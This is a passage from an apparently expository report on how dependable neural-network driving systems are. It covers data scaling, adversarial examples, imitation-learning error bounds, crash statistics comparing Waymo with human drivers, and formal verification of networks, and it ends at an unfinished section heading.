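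Collecting more driving data brings diminishing returns. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple network at NVIDIA on up to 8,192 hours of driving and measured how well it predicted the car's position three seconds ahead. They estimated that reducing the error by a further 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. These figures depend on the network, since a larger one matched the smaller one's best result with 63 per cent less data. They also depend on what the data contain. Almost 92 per cent of the recordings showed the car keeping its lane, so most additional hours would show the same thing.

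Which data a model is trained on may therefore matter more than how many hours of it there are. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns single-camera videos of rare events, such as dashcam clips, into training scenes, and reports that training on these scenes makes a driving model significantly more robust in simulation.

### Sensitivity to small changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often so slightly that a person would hardly notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If an attacker shifts every input of a neuron by a small amount η, upwards where the input's weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the neuron's weighted sum rises by

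η(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

With 200,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack raises the sum by 10 because every shift pushes it in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.02.

On the road, an attacker would more likely put a sticker on a traffic sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems, whereas earlier experiments had generally used academic models. Some attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but most did not carry over to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than expected, probably because commercial systems commonly store the location of a sign once they have detected it. To hide a stop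 sign, an attacker must then prevent detection throughout the car's approach, because a single correct detection may be enough for the system to register the sign. Results from testing a network alone can therefore overstate the danger to the whole car, although some attacks evidently work on commercial systems too.

Unintended changes can have a similar effect. Abrecht and colleagues describe detections that appear and disappear between almost identical video frames, which makes it hard for other software to track an object. The changing categories in the Tempe crash caused this problem, whether or not a neural network produced them.

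This sensitivity also makes testing less reliable. Engineers cannot test every image, so when a network handles one image correctly, they want to infer that it will handle very similar ones correctly too. Adversarial examples show that this inference can fail, and proving that none exist near a given image is computationally hard for large networks.

Developers can add adversarial examples to the training data, but Abrecht and colleagues note that this may reduce accuracy on ordinary images or robustness to other disturbances. According to SafeTRANS, protection against one type of change to the input does not carry over to others, and the usual mathematical definitions of a "small" change have little to do with what matters in a specific application. Naumann and colleagues tested only ordinary driving as they added data, so their results do not show whether larger driving networks are harder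 to fool.

### Errors that compound

A network trained to imitate good drivers learns from the situations good drivers get into. If it lets the car drift towards the kerb, the car enters a situation that is rare in the training data, so the network's next action is also more likely to be wrong.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that the network disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, that a drive lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the car is outside its lane. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the bound is

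J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²,

where J is the expected total cost, π the network's policy and π* the expert's. If a mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the extra cost would be at most εT. Take ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second. Then εT is 0.1, but εT² is 10, a hundred times as much.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally where the square comes from. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the car never gets back on track, all T − t + 1 steps from t onward are spoiled. Multiplying the probability by the number of spoiled steps and summing over t gives an average of about 4.9 spoiled steps for the same numbers. The chance of a mistake in the 100 steps is almost 10 per cent, and a mistake then spoils about 50 steps on average.

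The bound is a worst case. In some problems the cost does grow with the square of T, but a car that has drifted ten centimetres can usually steer back. In DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues propose to reduce the extra cost, the network drives and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. The program adds these corrections to the data, retrains the network and repeats the process. The extra cost is then roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the network's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can put the car in front of a lorry, u may be as large as T, and the extra cost may again grow with the square of T.

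Foster, Block and Misra later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), that plain imitation can also achieve growth in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a single policy capable of matching the expert is used at all time steps, and the loss is −ln p. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) found that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. More sophisticated policies or sufficiently varied expert data can prevent this.

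Compounding errors make the car less dependable. They also make accuracy on recorded driving poor evidence of how the car will drive. In the NVIDIA experiments, predictions kept improving as the training data grew to 8,192 hours, but in closed-loop simulation the distance the car covered before leaving the drivable area stopped improving after 256 hours, at about one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to situations missing from the training data.

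Waymo's results are more encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), based on about 500,000 hours of driving, found that simulated failures fell steadily as the company used more computation for training, although the fitted curve levels off above zero. A simulation counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The two studies are hard to compare because NVIDIA used camera images, a deliberately simple network and only two motorway scenarios, while Waymo's networks started from a finished description of the traffic. Scale can evidently reduce closed-loop failures, but some recent models still have the problem. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that its model often recovers poorly after a premature lane change, and attributes this to training data that consist mostly of expert driving.

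### Features spread over many neurons

The information that makes a network stop behind a school bus, for example, is usually spread over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. The network has no line of code for this behavior. Suppose a pedestrian activates neurons A and B, a cyclist B and C, and a wet road A and C. Together the three neurons distinguish all three cases, but no neuron stands for a single case. An engineer who changed B to correct an error about cyclists would also affect how the network responds to pedestrians.

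This is mainly a problem for perspicuity, and it explains why Cheng and colleagues could only partly link neurons to features of a scene. It also weakens verification. Abrecht and colleagues argue that if engineers cannot trace an error to its source, they cannot easily show that they have removed it, and have to rely mostly on statistical tests of a black box.

Researchers can recover some of the information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activity of a network's neurons. Jeon and colleagues divided the area around a simulated car into 64 cells and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. If a probe predicts better from the network's internal activity than from the raw input, the network has made that information easier to extract.

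With more training data, the networks drove better, represented their own plans more clearly and largely ignored irrelevant vehicles. In near-collisions, however, they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside a network, its plan often became safer, which suggests that the network used the prediction to plan. Probes are useful for diagnosis, but they detect only what researchers think to look for. Models that put their reasoning into words are not necessarily easier to inspect, because their stated reasons may not match their driving, as the title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* indicates.

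### Retraining

When a network makes a mistake, developers usually add examples of the situation and retrain it. Because the network uses the same weights in many situations, retraining can also change how it behaves in others. Abrecht and colleagues warn that extra data for an underrepresented case may affect performance on other cases.

Jeon and colleagues found a mild example of this trade-off when they trained imitation networks on successively larger datasets. The probes' predictions of other vehicles were best at about 10,000 scenes and then became slightly worse, while overall driving improved until about 20,000. The driving score alone would not have shown this decline. Retraining does not always involve such a trade-off. BLUE beat the model it builds on in every overall Fail2Drive measure, although those averages could hide a scenario that became worse.

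After developers update a network, a proof about its old weights or a record of miles driven with them is much weaker evidence of how the network will behave. Developers can rerun their earlier tests, but these cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend keeping the training data, settings and random seeds so that others can reproduce a network. These records help an investigator establish how a version was produced, but not what else the update changed.

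### Hand-written software has some of these problems too

Defenders of neural networks can reply that hand-written driving software has these difficulties too. Uber's hand-written prediction rules did not properly account for a woman crossing the road between junctions. Abrecht and colleagues regard the open-ended variety of road situations and the difficulty of evaluation as concerns for any component of an automated car. They regard only the problems of data and network characteristics as specific to deep learning. Naumann and colleagues write that traditional designs lose information between modules and let errors in one module compound in the next. Updates to conventional software also break things that used to work.

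The reply is largely right about incomplete specifications and rare events, and partly right about compounding errors and updates. It is weaker on sensitivity to small changes and on distributed features. A tiny change in a measurement can also cross a threshold in a hand-written rule, but a reviewer can find that threshold in the code.

Fail2Drive also included a rule-based driver, whose success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent on the changed routes. The comparison favoured this driver, because it received exact information from the simulator and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios. But they could write that extension in code that other people can read. A real car would have to recognise what is on the road before it could use such rules, and developers turned to neural networks for recognition because nobody could write adequate rules for it.

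## How many miles show that a car is dependable?

Developers who have no precise specification to check a driving network against can still let the car drive and count its crashes. The count reflects everything that affects the drive, including the network, the software around it and the remote staff who assist the car, but it does not show which of them caused or prevented a crash. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare crashes are.

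### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−pn). If this chance is 5 per cent or less and the car still gets through the n miles, one can reject a failure rate of p or higher at 95 per cent confidence. That requires

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3.0/p.

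In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. With p = 0.0000000109, about 275 million failure-free miles are needed. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million failure-free miles are enough for the rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for the rate of reported crashes.

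The 95 per cent means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the car is safer than people. The calculation also treats all miles as interchangeable, although a fault that appears only in snow would not show up in a million miles on dry roads.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers has a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

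### Showing an improvement

Passing this test shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Showing that they are better by a given margin requires comparing two rates, and random variation in a small count can hide the difference.

Kalra and Paddock consider a fleet whose true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The fleet's count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √43, or 6.6. The difference of 11 deaths is 1.645 standard deviations, which is just enough for 95 per cent confidence. But the fleet's actual count is as likely to be above 43 as below it, so a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer would fall short of that confidence about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching it, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles. A fleet only 5 per cent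 safer would have to drive 215 billion miles for the same chance.

Measuring the death rate itself is no easier. Estimating it to within 20 per cent requires observing about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, and a safer fleet would have to drive even further.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving cars before selling them to the public. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which was more than any they knew of. Waymo's recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 cars. A fleet of 3,000, driving around the clock as in their example, would cover 275 million miles in five months, though 11 billion miles would still take 17 years. But Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers while they built up their miles, so those miles are not evidence of what a company can know before release.

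### Software that must almost never fail

The problem is older than self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, which may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

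Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would shorten testing. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

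Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, two of them will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But independence is hard to establish. If the versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester would probably see no joint failure in 100 years. Knight and Leveson did observe joint failures when they ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and these were much more frequent than independence predicts.

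Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise judged that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Both papers imply that testing cannot show that software is very reliable, but not that very reliable software is impossible.

This conclusion is less discouraging for cars than for aircraft, because people hold cars to a lower standard. At an average of 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliable" (fewer than one failure in 10 million hours). Waymo's 271 million miles correspond to about 11 million hours at that speed. Testing a large fleet can therefore show whether its cars match human drivers, but not whether they are as reliable as flight controls should be.

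### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian statisticians reply that a developer already has evidence from simulations and closed courses before a car carries passengers. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into the simulated cars. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Statisticians express such evidence as a probability, called a prior, and update it with every mile driven.

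Let H be the human death rate, and suppose the earlier evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence that the fleet's rate is at most H/5. The remaining 10 per cent could lie anywhere above that. A cautious analyst places it just above H, because a fleet that is only slightly worse than people is the hardest kind of bad fleet to expose. The chance of n miles without a death is then at least e^(−Hn/5) for the good fleet and about e^(−Hn) for the bad one. The odds that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers start at 9 to 1 and grow to at least

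9 × e^(0.8Hn).

The odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, at about 86 million miles, which is less than a third of 275 million. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference because it assumes the least favourable prior that fits what the developer can justify.

The reduction in miles depends on the initial 90 per cent. If the evidence justifies starting at only 50 per cent, the fleet needs about 340 million miles, more than in the ordinary calculation. A single death divides the odds by at least five, and a developer who started at 90 per cent would then need at least 270 million miles. The argument therefore depends more on the simulations than on the road miles. If the simulations leave out the rare events that kill people, the 90 per cent is too high, and the first 86 million miles may not reveal the error.

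### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crash rates on a web page that it updates as crash reports to NHTSA become available. In late November 2026, the page's data still ended in June, by which time the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates the rate for average human drivers in the same places at 3.77.

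Its headline claims follow from these two rates. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,023 such crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182, which is 841 or 82 per cent fewer. Chance could shift a count of 182 by about 15 per cent either way, far too little to explain the gap.

The reductions are similar or larger for more serious crashes. Crashes in which any airbag inflated were 82 per cent rarer, and those with a serious or fatal injury 95 per cent rarer. The results vary more by type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction is only 48 per cent for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. In many of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car, which no software can entirely prevent.

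The human crash rate is less certain than Waymo's own. To calculate it, Waymo takes police reports and mileage from the counties where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the number of reported ones by 0.68.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a robotaxi company's, because the company records every crash that involves one of its cars. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first number would make any robotaxi fleet look almost twice as bad relative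 to human drivers as it is.

### The insurers' check

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In the July preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with the crash reports that operators of level 4 cars filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded those on private property, those that were not really crashes and those in which a human was driving, which left 736.

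Many of the 736 were scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver.

Waymo had driven almost exactly 50 million miles in that time, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The difference was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 in Los Angeles and 35 in San Francisco.

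In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the figure means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. It had two crashes, and human drivers would have been expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. Waymo's later data for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers.

The researchers had to judge crashes from the companies' own descriptions, nearly all of them partly blacked out. They counted every "maybe" against Waymo, which makes the result cautious. The check is less independent than it appears, because the mileage came from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier joined Waymo researchers in writing guidelines for such comparisons. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president described the cars as safer than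 human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Two benchmarks for the same cities

Waymo and IIHS agree that the cars crash less than people, but they disagree widely about how often people crash. Their injury crash rates per million miles are as follows:

| City | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Human drivers, according to Waymo | Human drivers, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
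| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference. Dividing the IIHS rates by 0.68 gives 1.96 and 2.54, very close to Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco the same division gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high. This affects the headline total, because about 500 of the 841 avoided crashes come from San Francisco.

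Geography is part of the explanation. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive, and dense city centres have more crashes per mile. Police reporting may also differ, and Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that this inconsistency may explain why IIHS found such a small reduction in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for the city has also changed from 7.91 in an earlier edition of its page, perhaps because the company has since expanded into quieter parts of the Bay Area.

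Comparing Waymo's own injury rates with the IIHS figures for human drivers is unfair to Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only those human drivers' crashes that were reported to the police. Waymo's rates are still lower, by 47 per cent in San Francisco, 50 in Los Angeles, 58 in Phoenix and 63 in Austin. These percentages are rough because the two sets of figures do not cover the same years, but they suggest that the choice of benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether it has one.

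The airbag figures support this. Waymo makes no correction for unreported airbag crashes, and the reduction in airbag crashes is still 82 per cent. Without the correction to its injury benchmark, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to 74 per cent.

### Other objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol played a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues themselves say that crashing less often than people do does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that the crash rate of sober and attentive people can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does compare its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulated collisions.

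Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison. According to the company, a study by Waymo with the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving cars built between 2018 and 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, though the second group still includes distracted and drunk drivers.

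Waymo's cars and human drivers also use different roads. Almost half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not correct for this. Waymo's weighting by location partly corrects for it, but does not adjust for the time of day, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow. Neither comparison includes freeways, so neither covers the work zone failures that led California to ban Waymo from freeways.

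Many robotaxis drive empty, as did 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study. This lowers Waymo's injury rate because there are fewer people to injure, not because the driving is better. But airbags inflate in an empty Waymo car too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Most of the advantage must therefore have another cause.

Critics can also object that Waymo evaluates its own safety. Its staff have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. Reviewers can check the method, but not whether the company recorded every mile and every crash correctly. Waymo points out that federal rules require it to report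 every crash with an alleged injury or an inflated airbag, and that NHTSA can act if it does not. Cruise's false report shows that a company can break such rules, but Waymo would have to hide several hundred crashes to account for the gap between its cars and human drivers, which would be much harder than leaving one fact out of one report.

### Operators that publish less

No one can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and Teoh and colleagues found that operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 incidents in their sample, ten of which a reasonable person might have reported. Without knowing how far Zoox's cars drove, nobody can tell whether ten is a lot. The same is true of Cruise, whose driverless cars had 41 such crashes before the company stopped operating them.

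Even if Tesla's robotaxis had had no injury crashes in their nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, the formula 3.0/p would rule out only a rate above 1.5 per million miles, which is about the human rate that IIHS measured. For deaths, 2 million miles are less than 1 per cent of the 275 million needed. Private owners have driven much farther with Full Self-Driving, but those miles do not show how dependable the software is on its own, because a person corrects its mistakes.

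The American reporting rules do not cover Chinese operators such as Baidu. To compare them with human drivers, outsiders would need crash reports, mileage and police data from Chinese cities, all with matching definitions.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads, including motorways, and counts the people killed rather than the vehicles involved.

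The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On ordinary streets in the four urban areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Operators of level 4 cars reported no fatal crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, but Waymo's driverless cars had covered only 50 million miles by then. Average drivers would have been involved in about one fatal crash over that distance.

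Over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, average human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has too few miles for a significant result. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury. If none of the three was fatal, luck would be a very poor explanation, because a fleet with the same rate of fatal crashes as human drivers would have none over this distance only 0.3 per cent of the time. It would have two or fewer 6 per cent of the time, and three or fewer 15 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because the human and Waymo data cover different cities and years, and the count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

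Serious injuries are the best available substitute for deaths, and the reduction in serious injuries is very large. Deaths may not fall by the same proportion, because a fault that makes a car fail to detect a person lying in the road at night might cause few injuries but several deaths.

### Software that keeps changing

Many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles. If one version drives 30 million miles before it is replaced, Waymo can expect about 20 injury crashes, which is enough to notice if the rate doubles. But 30 million miles without a death only rules out a rate above 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the national average.

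Waymo replies that researchers studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking also pool data from different versions and even different manufacturers. The company says that the pooled record measures the effect of its service so far, and that it evaluates each new release separately before putting it on the road. The results have been fairly steady. Teoh and colleagues found 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, although Waymo drove more than four times as far in 2024. This steadiness is evidence that Waymo's process for releasing software works, but it is weaker evidence about any particular release, because the same process also approved the release that drove past school buses.

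### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long criticised the industry's safety claims, objects that a fleet can crash far less often than human drivers overall and still be dangerous to one group of people or in one kind of situation.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a fault made Waymo's cars injure one child beside a school bus every 20 million miles. That would be about 14 children over the 271.3 million miles, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. The real school bus fault led to citations but no collisions, so it did not affect the crash rate.

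Besides an average, Waymo publishes results for eleven types of crash, and reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists. These figures make it unlikely that the cars protect their passengers at the expense of people outside. But the types come from databases of crashes by human drivers, which have no category for mistakes that people rarely make, such as moving off with someone trapped under the car.

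Finer categories also contain fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 62 per cent below to 269 per cent above. Waymo's later, larger data suggest that its cars are much safer for cyclists than human drivers are. Measuring the crash rate for a category as narrow as children near school buses would take far more miles, and the software would change many times before the fleet had driven them.

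## What can be proved about a neural network's decisions?

A crash record contains only situations the cars have encountered. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about a model of the system, can cover every situation in a defined range, however rare. For a single decision, verification checks whether the network's output stays within a set of safe outputs for every input in a given region. The program that does this needs the network's weights and exact descriptions of the region and the safe outputs.

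A common property to check is local robustness. As Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, define it, a network f is robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ε is a limit that the researchers choose. If the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, an ε of 1/255 lets every pixel become roughly one brightness step lighter or darker.

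This definition avoids the specification gap because it requires only that the network give the same answer for nearly identical images, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. But the proof covers only images close to the ones researchers choose, and a network that mistakes a pedestrian for empty road can still meet the definition if it makes the same mistake on all the nearby images. Other properties concern what the output means, such as the rule about leftward speed that Cheng and colleagues checked.

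### Bounding the output

Take a network with one input x, which can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the output y is safe if it is at most 0.3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network layer by layer. Here 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2, and y is at most 0.4.

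This bound is above the limit, but it does not show that the network is unsafe. The true maximum is 0.2, because one neuron is always zero when the other is positive. The interval calculation leaves out this connection, so it includes the impossible case where both neurons reach their highest values at once.

Splitting the region at x = 0.5 restores the connection. Between 0.4 and 0.5, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 0.2. Between 0.5 and 0.6, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 0.2. The bound is now 0.2 in both halves, which proves that the network is safe. Branch and bound automates this method. It computes bounds, splits any part of the region where they are too loose, and repeats until it has proved every part safe, found an unsafe input or run out of time.

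The leading tools start from tighter bounds and so need fewer splits. They give each neuron an upper limit that depends on its input instead of a fixed highest value. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, then max(0, z) is never more than 0.5z + 0.1. For the two neurons in the example, this gives

h₁ ≤ x − 0.4 and h₂ ≤ 0.6 − x.

When the program adds these limits, x cancels out, which leaves y ≤ 0.2 without any split. Such limits are rarely exact in deep networks, so the tools combine them with branch and bound.

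Baluta and colleagues call a method sound if every property it proves holds. It is also complete if a counterexample exists whenever a proof fails. Interval bounds alone are sound but not complete, as the example shows.

### Why the number of cases explodes

A neuron is undecided if its weighted sum can be positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others. Once a program has fixed every neuron as zero or positive, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, a 91-digit number when n is 300. Many combinations never occur, and a program with good bounds can discard large groups of them at once, but neither helps in every case.

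In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that an unsafe input is easy to check by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in explaining why very large networks still cannot be verified.

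Verifying a neural network can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1, in which case the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 instead of 0. The expression a − max(0, 2a − 1) is zero if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a network adds up such terms for all conditions and all inputs, its output can reach zero only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

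### Aircraft advisories and small photographs

Katz and colleagues applied their method to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes in five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. The researchers wrote ten properties. Checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 checks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

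In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Much of the improvement comes from branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds but never splits the region, proved only 54 of the 139.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the competition's main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between tasks:

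| Task | Weights and constants per network | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in a computer-generated image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Digits, house numbers and small photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
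| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Tools can handle some networks with tens of millions of weights if only five inputs vary, but have more trouble with much smaller networks that take in whole images, so size is evidently not the only obstacle. The overall figure of 94 per cent depends on the choice of tasks. Almost a third of the checks were on sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, whereas the organisers of some image tasks had removed the easiest cases.

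The competition's driving tasks are much simpler than what a car faces. One is to determine whether a detector still finds an object after small changes to an image, but the detector is a cut-down version of a standard design, and the image is 52 by 52 pixels.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 66 per cent. For the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, these figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

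Verification tools are also software and can be wrong. The competition recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding is another difficulty, because many methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds every intermediate result. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

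### Guarantees from sampling

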